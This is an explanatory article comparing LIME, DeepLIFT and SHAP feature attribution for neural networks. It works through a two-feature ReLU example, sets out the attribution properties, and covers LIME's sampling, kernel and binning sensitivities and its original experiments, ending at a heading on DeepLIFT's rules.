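# LIME, DeepLIFT and SHAP: how three feature attribution methods explain neural network predictions, and where they differ

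## What a feature attribution says about a prediction

A feature attribution is a list of numbers for one prediction of a machine learning model. Each number measures how far one feature of the input (a column in a table, a word in a sentence, a pixel or a patch of pixels in a picture) pushed the prediction up or down. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) calls attribution a typical approach to explaining neural networks, the family of models behind most current image and language systems. These networks can have millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a prediction directly from them.

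Three of the best-known attribution methods date from 2016 and 2017. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which runs the model on altered copies of the input and fits a small linear model to the results. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presented DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a neutral reference input and passes the difference in output back through the network's layers. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which applies a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

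Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. The explanation gives sneezing and headache positive weights and the absence of fatigue a negative one, and a doctor can compare this list with what she knows about flu. The list is local, so another patient with the same prediction may get a different one. A high weight for headache means that the model's output depended on the headache, but it is not evidence about what causes flu. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that confusing what a model depends on with what causes the outcome is a major source of misreading in high-stakes settings.

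Methods meant to measure the contribution of each feature can give quite different results for the same prediction. Deng and colleagues show heat maps from nine attribution methods for one picture of a bird, and the maps differ visibly. This can happen without a mistake in any of the methods, and looking at what a network computes helps explain why.

### Layers, logits and probabilities

A neural network is a function made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a large collection of examples.

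Without the nonlinear step, the layers would together compute one linear function, and attribution would be easy. In a linear function, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and one treated as neutral, regardless of the other features. But a ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative sum, so a change in one feature may have a large effect or none, depending on the rest of the input.

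In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

An attribution explains a single number, which the user has to choose. Ribeiro and colleagues explain the probability of a class, while Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the logit. In their example, a two-class network has the logit x₁ + x₂, and both features are zero in the reference, where the probability is 0.5. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the probability is almost exactly 1, and x₁ gets the whole rise of 0.5. If both features are 100, the probability is still almost exactly 1, but the two features share the rise at 0.25 each. The score of x₁ has halved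 even though its contribution to the logit has doubled, so comparing probability scores across inputs would be misleading.

### A network with two features

A network small enough to work out by hand already contains the difficulty:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

The feature x₁ raises the output once it is large enough to overcome the constant −1, and x₂ lowers the output. The input to explain is (3, 1), where the output is ReLU(3 − 1 − 1) = 1. The reference input, which represents "nothing present", is (0, 0), where the output is ReLU(−1) = 0. An attribution therefore has to account for an increase of 1.

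A mask is a list of ones and zeros with one entry per feature, so two features have four possible masks. A one means that the feature keeps its actual value, and a zero switches the feature off by setting it to its reference value.

| Mask | Features present | Input to the network | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | x₁ only | (3, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 1) | x₂ only | (0, 1) | 0 |
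| (1, 1) | both | (3, 1) | 1 |

Adding x₂ when x₁ is absent doesn't change the output, which is already at its floor of zero. When x₁ is present, adding x₂ lowers the output by 1. Similarly, adding x₁ raises the output by 2 when x₂ is absent and by only 1 when x₂ is present. Both 0 and −1 are therefore correct values for the effect of x₂, but an attribution gives each feature only one number.

The example comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, who use this network in an appendix, at the same input and with the same reference. They set beside it a second network:

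ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The wiring differs, since the subtraction of 1 now happens inside the first ReLU, but the two networks give the same output for every input. Suppose that x₁ is at least 1. Then ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) are both equal to x₁ − 1, and the rest of the calculation is identical. Now suppose that x₁ is below 1. In the original network the quantity ReLU(x₁) − 1 is negative, and subtracting ReLU(x₂) cannot make it positive, so the output is 0. In the second network ReLU(x₁ − 1) is 0, subtracting ReLU(x₂) again leaves nothing positive, and the output is also 0. (A misprint in the appendix gives both networks the same outer formula, but the proof there makes the intended one clear.)

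However, the two networks differ internally. At the reference, the last ReLU receives −1 in the original network and 0 in the second. This difference may affect the scores from a method that works through the layers, but not from one that uses only the networks' outputs.

### The additive form

Lundberg and Lee observed that several attribution methods, developed from quite different starting points, all produce an explanation of the same shape. The explanation is itself a small model, g, which takes a mask z′ and returns an estimate of the network's output under that mask:

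g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

With M features, φ₀ is the estimate when every feature is off, and φᵢ is the amount that feature i adds when it is on. The values φ₁ to φ_M are the attribution.

LIME has this form because it fits a linear model over masks. Ribeiro and colleagues write the model without a constant, which is equivalent to setting φ₀ to zero. DeepLIFT has this form if φ₀ is the output at the reference and each φᵢ is the contribution assigned to feature i. The older methods built on Shapley values, the game-theoretic quantity behind SHAP, also have it. Lundberg and Lee count six such methods in all. Deng and colleagues use the same grouping in their survey, but they include DeepLIFT only with Rescale, the simpler of its two rules for nonlinear units.

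The methods differ in what a zero in the mask means. Where the mask has a zero, LIME removes a word from a text or greys out a patch of an image. In DeepLIFT, a zero stands for the feature's reference value, which the user chooses.

The shared additive form makes the three methods' coefficients comparable but not necessarily equal, as the two-feature network shows. To match the outputs for "none", "x₁ only" and "x₂ only", g needs φ₀ = 0, φ₁ = 2 and φ₂ = 0. It then predicts 2 for "both", where the network gives 1. No choice of the three coefficients reproduces all four outputs, so every method must leave some error. LIME fits a weighted compromise across the masks. DeepLIFT makes g exact for "none" and "both" and never runs the network on the masks in between. SHAP is exact for the same two masks but also uses those in between, averaging each feature's effect over the orders in which features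 can be added. Sarpong and Commey make the general point that these methods differ in how they compute the coefficients, not in the form of g.

### The gradient and integrated gradients

The gradient seems to be a simpler answer. It lists the slope of the output with respect to each feature. At (3, 1) it is (1, −1), so a small increase in x₁ raises the output by the same amount, and a small increase in x₂ lowers it by the same amount.

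The gradient is unsatisfying as an attribution because it describes only how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. It is zero wherever the output has levelled off, even if a feature did much to bring it to that level. Multiplying each slope by the feature's distance from the reference also gives the wrong total, since the results are 3 and −1, which sum to 2, but the output rose by only 1.

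The method of integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as a remedy, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input. It then multiplies each feature's average slope by the distance which that feature has moved. With r for the reference, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( r + α(x − r) ) dα

where α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. In the two-feature network the line passes through the points (3α, α), and the last ReLU receives 3α − 1 − α, or 2α − 1. Over the first half of the line this is negative, the output stays at zero and both slopes are zero. Over the second half the slopes are 1 and −1. The averages are therefore ½ and −½, and the scores are 3 × ½ = 1.5 for x₁ and 1 × (−½) = −0.5 for x₂. They sum to 1, as they should.

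### Four properties

There are no known correct attributions to check a method against. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between a badly behaved model, a badly behaved attribution method, and problems caused by the test's own artificial inputs. Much of the literature therefore argues from properties that a good attribution should have. Four of these properties matter most for LIME, DeepLIFT and SHAP.

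*Completeness* means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the output at the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues call this summation-to-delta, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. In the example, the scores must sum to 1. This requirement alone is weak, since scores of 100 and −99 would also meet it.

*Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature's effect is at least as large as before, whichever other features are present, the feature's score does not fall. In the example, x₁ adds 2 without x₂ and 1 with it. If retraining changed those figures to 2 and 1.5, a consistent method could not give x₁ a lower score than before. Lundberg and Lee use consistency and completeness in their proof that Shapley values are the only solution of additive form.

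*Symmetry* means that two features with the same effect in every subset of the others get the same score. Sundararajan and colleagues use a similar name for a different condition, which applies only when swapping two inputs never changes the function's output and the inputs have equal values. The two conditions differ in their example, min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with reference (0, 0). Either feature alone leaves the output at 0 and both together raise it to 1, so symmetry over subsets requires a score of ½ each. Integrated gradients gives the full score of 1 to x₁, the smaller input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

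*Implementation invariance* means that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. The argument for it is that chance, such as the random starting point of training, can decide which of two equivalent sets of weights a network ends up with, and the attributions should not depend on which one it is. Integrated gradients has this property because gradients depend only on the function. LIME has it too, apart from the randomness in which altered inputs it draws, because it uses only the network's outputs. DeepLIFT lacks it, as Sundararajan and colleagues showed by constructing the pair of networks above.

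### What each method needs

The choice between methods often depends on access to the model and on running time. DeepLIFT needs access to the model's layers, so someone who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot use it. Someone with full access may find thousands of runs per prediction too slow. Lundberg and Lee offer a version of SHAP for each situation, Kernel SHAP, which needs only the model's outputs, and Deep SHAP, which uses its layers.

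The number of masks needed to calculate exact Shapley values doubles with each added feature. The two-feature network has 4 masks, while an input with 20 features has more than a million. Sarpong and Commey regard exact calculation as generally infeasible for more than 20 features. Kernel SHAP can use a sample of the masks instead. If a background set (a sample of inputs whose results the method averages) replaces the single reference, each mask needs a run for every input in the set.

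| Method | Access to the model | Reference | Runs for one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs only | None by name, but the user must decide what replaces a feature that is off | One per altered input; 5,000 in a timing example by Ribeiro and colleagues |
| DeepLIFT | All layers | Yes | One forward run on the input, one on the reference, one backward pass |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs only | Yes, or a background set | 2^M masks for M features if exact, fewer with sampling |
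| Deep SHAP | All layers | Yes; the average input in the original version | Similar to DeepLIFT |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Yes | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations |

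## How LIME fits a linear model around one input

A network can be too complicated for a linear model to approximate as a whole and still behave almost linearly near a single input. LIME therefore fits a linear model, called a surrogate, that approximates the network only near the input being explained. Since LIME uses only the model's outputs, the same procedure works for a random forest or any other model that returns a number.

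### The algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues state the goal as an optimisation problem. Among all surrogates g of some simple kind, LIME looks for the one with the smallest value of

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here L is the error of g as an imitation of the model f, π is a weight that makes errors close to the original input count for more, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the usual version g is a linear model over masks, and Ω is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more. This keeps the explanation short enough to read. The procedure has six steps:

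1. Divide the input into features that a person can recognise and that LIME can switch off, such as words or patches of an image. The network itself may work with different quantities, such as the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model.
2. Draw N random masks. The original version first draws how many features to keep and then which ones.
3. Turn each mask z′ into an altered input z and run the network on it to get f(z).
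4. Give each altered input the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ is the kernel width. The weight is 1 for an unaltered copy and about 0.37 at a distance of σ.
5. Choose K features with Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. LIME relaxes the penalty until K features have coefficients other than zero.
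6. Fit a linear model to those K features alone, by choosing the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

LIME uses Lasso as a shortcut because comparing every possible set of K features would take too long. The separate fit in step 6 is useful because the Lasso penalty also shrinks the coefficients it keeps.

The LIME package, which most people use, departs from this description in several ways. Its documentation lists ridge regression as the default for the final fit. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients, which pulls them towards zero without removing any. Lasso is available for choosing features, but by default the package adds them one at a time for explanations of up to six features. For more than six, it fits all features at once and keeps those with the largest weights. The package also gives the surrogate a constant term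 and uses the kernel exp(−D²/2ν²). The original formula has neither the constant term nor the 2 in the kernel. The kernel widths below are values of ν.

The time LIME takes to explain one prediction depends on how long the model takes to run, not on the size of the training data. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, but about 10 minutes for one from Inception, a Google image network.

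Surrogates of this kind cannot capture some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Switching patches on and off cannot reveal this rule, because the tone is a property of the whole picture. A linear surrogate may also fit badly if the network is strongly nonlinear even close to the input. The package reports R², the share of the weighted variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, so a user can notice a poor fit.

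### The two-feature network

The network from the previous section has only two input features, so LIME can use all four masks instead of a sample. The network outputs 0 with neither feature present, 2 with x₁ only, 0 with x₂ only and 1 with both.

Suppose first that all four masks have the same weight. The least-squares score of a feature is then the average output with the feature on minus the average output with it off. This gives (2 + 1)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 1.5 for x₁ and (0 + 1)/2 − (0 + 2)/2 = −0.5 for x₂, with a constant of 0.25. At the input itself, the surrogate predicts 0.25 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.25, while the network outputs 1. The surrogate's predictions for the other three masks are also off by 0.25 each.

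A narrower kernel gives more weight to masks with few features off. If D is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between a mask and the mask of all ones, D² is the number of features that are off. Each missing feature then multiplies the weight by the same factor, q = exp(−1/2ν²), and the four masks have weights 1, q, q and q². The least-squares solution is

φ₁ = (1 + 2q)/(1 + q), φ₂ = −1/(1 + q), φ₀ = 1/(1 + q)²

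| Kernel width | Constant | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum of scores | Prediction at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.20 | −0.80 | 0.40 | 1.04 |
| 1.06 (package default for two columns) | 0.37 | 1.39 | −0.61 | 0.78 | 1.15 |
| Very large (equal weights) | 0.25 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

The score of x₁ is a weighted average of its effect when x₂ is present, which is 1 and has weight 1, and its effect when x₂ is absent, which is 2 and has weight q. The score of x₂ is the same kind of average of −1 and 0. A narrow kernel makes q close to 0, so each score is almost entirely the effect of removing that feature while the other stays. As the kernel gets very wide, q approaches 1 and the two effects count almost equally, which brings the score close to what game theorists call a Banzhaf value.

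With a very narrow kernel, the surrogate matches the network for the input and for the two masks with one feature off, but it predicts 1 for the empty mask, where the network gives 0. Its scores of 1 and −1 equal the gradient at (3, 1) only by coincidence, because LIME measures how much the output changes when x₁ falls from 3 to 0 and when x₂ falls from 1 to 0, not the slopes.

LIME does not guarantee completeness, which here requires the scores to sum to 1, and only those in the last row do. Leaving out the constant also changes the scores. With equal weights, x₁ then gets 1.67 and x₂ gets −0.33.

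### Text, images and tables

The LIME package has a separate version for each kind of data, and the versions differ in what counts as a feature and how LIME switches it off.

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | A distinct word | A patch of similar pixels | A range of values in one column |
| When off | LIME deletes the word everywhere | Another colour or image fills the patch | LIME draws a value from another range |
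| Samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance between masks | Cosine | Cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes the procedure for text. LIME draws the number of distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then chooses the words at random. If "good" occurs ten times in a review and LIME chooses it, all ten disappear. The cosine distance from the original text is 1 minus the square root of the share of distinct words that remain. The package multiplies this distance by 100 and so lists the width as 25. A text that has lost half its distinct words has a weight of 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths has a weight of about 0.02.

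Images need an extra step because a single pixel means little to a person and there are too many pixels to sample. LIME first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour or brightness. The default algorithm, quickshift, describes each pixel by three colour values and two position values, then groups pixels whose values are close. The original version switches a superpixel off by turning it grey, which can produce images unlike any in the network's training data. The package lets the user set the replacement colour, although the LIME documentation doesn't explain this setting.

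In tables, a number such as an age has no obvious "off" state, so LIME divides each numeric column into ranges, or bins. By default, it uses four bins, each containing a quarter of the training data. If a person is 41 and the bin runs from 37 to 48, the feature is "age between 37 and 48", and it is on in every altered input whose age falls in that range.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the package creates these inputs. For each column, it picks one of the four bins at random. It then draws a value from a normal distribution truncated at the edges of that bin, using the mean and standard deviation of the training data in the bin. The mask has a one wherever the chosen bin contains the original value, so each feature is on in about a quarter of the samples. The package samples each column independently, even if the columns are strongly correlated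 in the data.

The default kernel for tables does little to make the explanation local. With the width in the documentation, an altered row that differs from the original in every column has a weight of exp(−1/1.125), or 0.41, regardless of the number of columns. Garreau and von Luxburg write the default as the square root of 0.75 times the number of columns, which would raise this weight to 0.51. In either case, the fit uses samples from across the whole data set and gives each at least 41% of full weight.

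### The original experiments

In the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a type of classifier that predates modern neural networks, to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The messages came from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection from online discussion groups. The classifier labeled 94% of the test messages correctly. But when they explained one prediction with LIME, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern specific to this collection, which wouldn't help it classify other texts.

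The LIME repository contains a similar case with a random forest that reached 92.4% accuracy. For one message, the forest gave atheism a probability of 0.57, and LIME gave scores of 0.14 to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", another header word. Deleting both words checks the surrogate directly, because if the scores are right, the probability should fall to 0.31. The repository's blog post reports that the real probability after deletion was close to this. The test is useful and any user can repeat it, but this example covers only one message and two words.

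Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME more broadly, on models whose important features they could identify directly. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, and limited each model to using at most ten words per review. Ten-word LIME explanations recovered more than 90% of the words the models used. A simpler method, which deletes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes, did much worse on the decision trees. Deleting a single word often has no effect on a tree's output, so this method can miss words that matter jointly. LIME avoids this problem by deleting many words at once. However, these models are far simpler than the networks people usually want to explain.

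Other experiments asked whether explanations help people. In one of them, the subjects had to choose between two newsgroup classifiers. The researchers had trained the first on the original messages and the second on messages from which they had removed many of the misleading words. To find out which was really better, they collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects. The accuracies point in opposite directions:

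| Classifier | Newsgroup test messages | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who looked only at the usual test accuracy would choose the wrong classifier. The subjects were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw each classifier's six-word explanations for six messages and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The four conditions, with 100 subjects each, paired an explanation method (LIME or the simpler deletion method) with a way of choosing the messages (at random, or so that the explanations together covered as many important words as possible).

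Subjects in all four conditions were good at finding the better classifier, and they did best with LIME and messages chosen for coverage. Choosing messages this way greatly improved the results. The simpler method also worked well, so much of the benefit seems to come from seeing any reasonable list of influential words.

In a further experiment, such workers improved the worse classifier by marking words that it should ignore. Ten workers each saw ten explanations of ten words each, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker without the marked words. Five new workers then repeated the task on each of the ten retrained classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers in the last round. Accuracy on the new web pages rose, although the workers had never seen those pages. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so three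 rounds took just under 11 minutes. When the messages were chosen for coverage, the workers removed about 200 words along each path of three rounds.

The best-known LIME experiment used a deliberately bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten predictions, without explanations, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong: a husky in snow was labeled a wolf, and a wolf without snow was labeled a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again.

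| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the explanations may not have caused all of it. The same people judged the same pictures twice, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations. Some subjects might have noticed the snow anyway, since 12 had already done so. The flaw also suited LIME, because snow occupies its own patches of the picture and the subjects could recognise it immediately. The experiment therefore shows that LIME can reveal a simple, visible flaw to people with some training, but it does not measure how often LIME finds subtler flaws or suggests flaws that aren't there.

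### What the scores converge to

LIME's scores depend on random samples, but with enough samples they should settle at fixed values. With a formula for these values, researchers can check whether LIME gives sensible answers for models they already understand. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived the first such formula, which covers linear models on tabular data.

The derivation starts from the standard solution for weighted least squares. Let Z be a table with one row per sample, containing a one for the constant followed by the mask, let W hold the weights, and let y hold the model's outputs. The coefficients are then

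β = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

As the number of samples n grows, ZᵀWZ/n and ZᵀWy/n approach their expected values. The bins for different columns are independent, so the expected value of ZᵀWZ/n is a matrix simple enough that the researchers could invert it by hand.

Garreau and von Luxburg found that for a linear model, each LIME score is proportional to the gradient, which is the model's coefficient for that feature. Features that the model ignores get zero. In one test, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂ and the table had eight more columns that the model didn't use. LIME gave x₁ about 11.4, x₂ about −4.1 and the other columns approximately zero. It found the right features with the right signs, but the factor of proportionality was different for each feature, so the scores for x₁ and x₂ differed almost threefold in size even though their coefficients were equally large. Garreau and von Luxburg concluded that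 users should not read much into the exact size of a score.

This first analysis simplified the method by calculating distances from the actual values instead of the bins. The same researchers' later paper, Garreau and von Luxburg's study of tabular LIME, covers the package's default weights and any bounded model, leaving aside only the ridge penalty and the selection of features. With a very wide kernel and p bins per column, the formula for feature j is

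βⱼ = p/(p − 1) × ( E[f | same bin] − E[f] )

where E[f] is the model's average output over all samples and E[f | same bin] is the average over samples in which column j is in its original bin. This is the same as the average output when the feature is on minus the average when it is off, which is how the score of 1.5 arose in the two-feature network.

The formula also confirms that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, so small changes in a model cannot change its explanation by much. Any column that the model does not use has a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. But for models that divide the input space into boxes and give each box one output, as decision trees do, Garreau and von Luxburg found artefacts that could mislead a user.

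Text requires a separate calculation because LIME deletes words rather than replacing them with other values. Mardaoui and Garreau tried a model that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. In a review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave these three words large scores and the rest scores near zero. For a linear model on text, they found that a word's score is about 1.36 times the model's coefficient times the word's TF-IDF value. TF-IDF is high for words that are frequent in the text but rare in the whole collection. They derived this result for a very wide kernel, but it also agreed well with runs at the default settings. Garreau and Mardaoui extended the analysis to images in 2021.

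### How the settings change the scores

The formulas also show how much the scores depend on choices that have little to do with the model. The number of bins is an example. In the default version for tables, the score that LIME gives a feature of a linear model is

(coefficient in the model) × (average value in the feature's own bin − average of the other bins' averages)

Suppose a column's values are spread evenly between −10 and 10 and the input has the value 1. With four bins, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the input falls in the bin with average 2.5. The other three bins average −0.83, so LIME multiplies the model's coefficient by the difference, 3.33. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the input falls in the middle bin. The other four bins also average 0, so the score is zero whatever the model's coefficient is.

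Garreau and von Luxburg showed this effect with a linear model on ten such columns. Moving from four bins to five reduced all ten scores to almost nothing, although neither the model nor the input had changed.

Binning also means that two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, even if the model gives them very different outputs. In the example with four bins, values of 0.1 and 4.9 both lead to a factor of 3.33. But a value of −0.1 is in the next bin and leads to a factor of −3.33, so a tiny change in the input reverses the sign of the score. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such boundaries could explain the instability that other researchers had observed in LIME. A user can choose narrower bins or turn binning off, but the features are then harder to read.

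The kernel width can also change the sign of a score. Suppose that in a two-feature network, one feature lowers the output by 1 when the other is present but raises it by 2 when the other is absent. Its score is the weighted average (−1 + 2q)/(1 + q), where q is the weight on the absent case relative to the present case and grows with the kernel width. The score is negative for widths below about 0.85 and positive for larger ones. Both are correct summaries of the two effects, mixed in proportions that depend on the width.

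Such changes occur with real data. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a nonlinear model on measurements of wines and calculated LIME's scores for a range of widths, with 100 runs at each. The score of one of the first four features changed sign as the width grew. In a text example, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default width is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the width.

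In the simplified version of LIME, some choices of width can hide a feature that matters. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the width from 1 to 0.53 for the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, the score of x₂ fell to about zero, while the score of x₁ remained clearly different from zero. This failure does not occur with the package's default weights, because the scores for a linear model then do not depend on the width.

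At extremely small widths, the ridge penalty starts to matter. Garreau and von Luxburg state, and show in plots, that all scores go to zero as the width does. But in the two-feature network, plain least squares gives scores of 1 and −1 in the same limit. The penalty seems to cause the difference. Suppose LIME draws each of the four masks 1,250 times and uses a width of 0.25. A sample with one feature off has a weight of only about 0.0003, so the 1,250 copies of such a mask have a combined weight of 0.42, less than the default penalty of 1. The scores shrink to about 0.30 and −0.30. A user who narrows the kernel to get a more local explanation may therefore get scores near zero and mistake them for evidence that the features have no effect.

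### Variation from run to run

LIME draws new masks each time, so two runs on the same prediction can give different scores. How much the scores differ depends partly on how well a linear model fits. If the network's output were exactly a sum of separate effects of the features, any reasonable set of masks would give the same coefficients. In the two-feature network, the linear model is always off by 0.25 under equal weights, and the scores vary because some masks are drawn more often than others by chance. Each score has a standard deviation of about 0.05 with 100 random masks and about 0.007 with 5,000. On tables, the random values inside each bin add more noise.

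Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weights to make LIME fairly robust to this noise. But many samples get low weights and so contribute little to the fit. A standard formula for the equivalent number of equally weighted samples is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For a long text, 5,000 samples are equivalent to about 3,300 at the default kernel width and about 840 at a width of 0.05. A narrower kernel therefore makes the explanation more local, but also less stable unless the user draws more samples.

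Mathematical guarantees offer little help in choosing the number of samples. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores for text stabilize with enough samples, but their condition includes the ninth power of the number of distinct words and the factor exp(10/ν²). At the default width ν, this factor alone is about 10⁶⁹. The condition is sufficient but clearly not necessary, since runs with 5,000 samples agreed well with their formulas. Those runs used short texts with a few dozen distinct words, though, and a longer text could need more samples.

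Choosing K features can make small variations look large. If two words have almost the same score and only one fits on the list, chance may decide which the user sees. In their analyses of LIME, Garreau and his co-authors switched off this selection and showed the distribution of each score over many runs, usually 100. A user could do the same with a few runs and distrust any score whose sign or rank keeps changing.

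More samples reduce the noise, but halving the spread takes four times as many runs of the model. This soon becomes impractical for an image network that already needs minutes per explanation. For tabular data, the package also offers Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the samples more evenly than independent draws do.

Another remedy is to draw altered inputs from the neighbourhood, instead of drawing them widely and giving most of them a low weight. For text, LIME could choose the number of deleted words with probabilities proportional to the kernel weights and fit the surrogate with equal weights. The scores would converge to the same values, since texts with each number of deletions would have the same total influence as before. At a width of 0.05, all 5,000 samples would count fully instead of being equivalent to 840 equally weighted ones, which would cut the spread by a factor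 of roughly 2.4 without extra model evaluations.

The package lets the user fix the random seed so that every run gives identical scores. This does not make the scores more accurate, because the seed only determines which of the many possible samples the user gets.

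## How DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference back through the network

DeepLIFT scores every feature using two forward runs, one on the input and one on the reference, and one backward pass, without LIME's random sampling. The gradient takes about as little computation, but Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to replace it in situations where the gradient is misleading.

### Saturation and thresholds

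One such situation arises in a small network whose output stops responding to its inputs:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂)

The output rises with the sum of the two inputs, from 0 when both are 0 to 1 when the sum reaches 1. It then saturates, staying at 1 however much the inputs grow. When both inputs are 1, a slight change in either doesn't change the output, so both gradients are zero. Setting one input to 0 doesn't change the output either, because the other is enough to keep it at 1. Gradients and the deletion of single features therefore both give each input zero importance, although together the inputs account for the whole output.

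The other problem is that a tiny change in the input can make the score jump at a threshold. A popular improvement on the gradient multiplies it by the input. For a single unit, ReLU(x − 10), this method gives a score of 0 at x = 9.9, where the gradient is 0. At x = 10.1 the gradient is 1 and the score is 10.1, although the output is only 0.1. The remaining −10 is assigned to the bias.

The difference between the output and its value at the reference has neither defect. It is 1 in the saturated network and 0.1 just above the threshold, and it never jumps.

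How often saturation and thresholds cause problems depends on the network. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), who first described DeepLIFT in *Not Just A Black Box*, point to recurrent networks, whose gates use functions that are almost flat at high and low inputs. But Shrikumar and colleagues later found that gradient times input did about as well as integrated gradients, which avoids both problems, in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They inferred that the two problems rarely arise on that data.

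### Contributions and multipliers

DeepLIFT records the output of every unit on both runs. If a unit t has the value t on the input and t⁰ on the reference, its difference from reference is Δt = t − t⁰. DeepLIFT divides this difference among the units x₁ to xₙ that feed into t, and the share of xᵢ is its contribution C(xᵢ, t). The contributions must add up:

C(x₁, t) + … + C(xₙ, t) = Δt

This is completeness, but it applies at every layer, not just between the input and the final output. A user can therefore stop the backward pass early and read the scores of an intermediate layer. The documentation for Kundaje Lab's original *DeepLIFT* software suggests doing this for some image tasks, where a higher layer may give better results than the pixels.

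To get from one layer to the next, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that caused it:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

It resembles a slope, except that a slope describes an infinitely small step and a multiplier covers the whole distance from the reference. Multipliers follow a chain rule like the one for gradients. If x affects z through the intermediate units y₁, y₂ and so on, then

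m(x, z) = m(x, y₁) m(y₁, z) + m(x, y₂) m(y₂, z) + …

This rule preserves completeness. The contributions to each yⱼ are complete, so multiplying each difference Δxᵢ by its multiplier m(xᵢ, yⱼ) and summing over i gives Δyⱼ. Multiplying each Δyⱼ by m(yⱼ, z) and summing over j then gives Δz.

The backward pass starts at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the features. A feature's score is its final multiplier times its difference from the reference, so a feature that equals its reference value scores zero.

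### The Linear and Rescale rules

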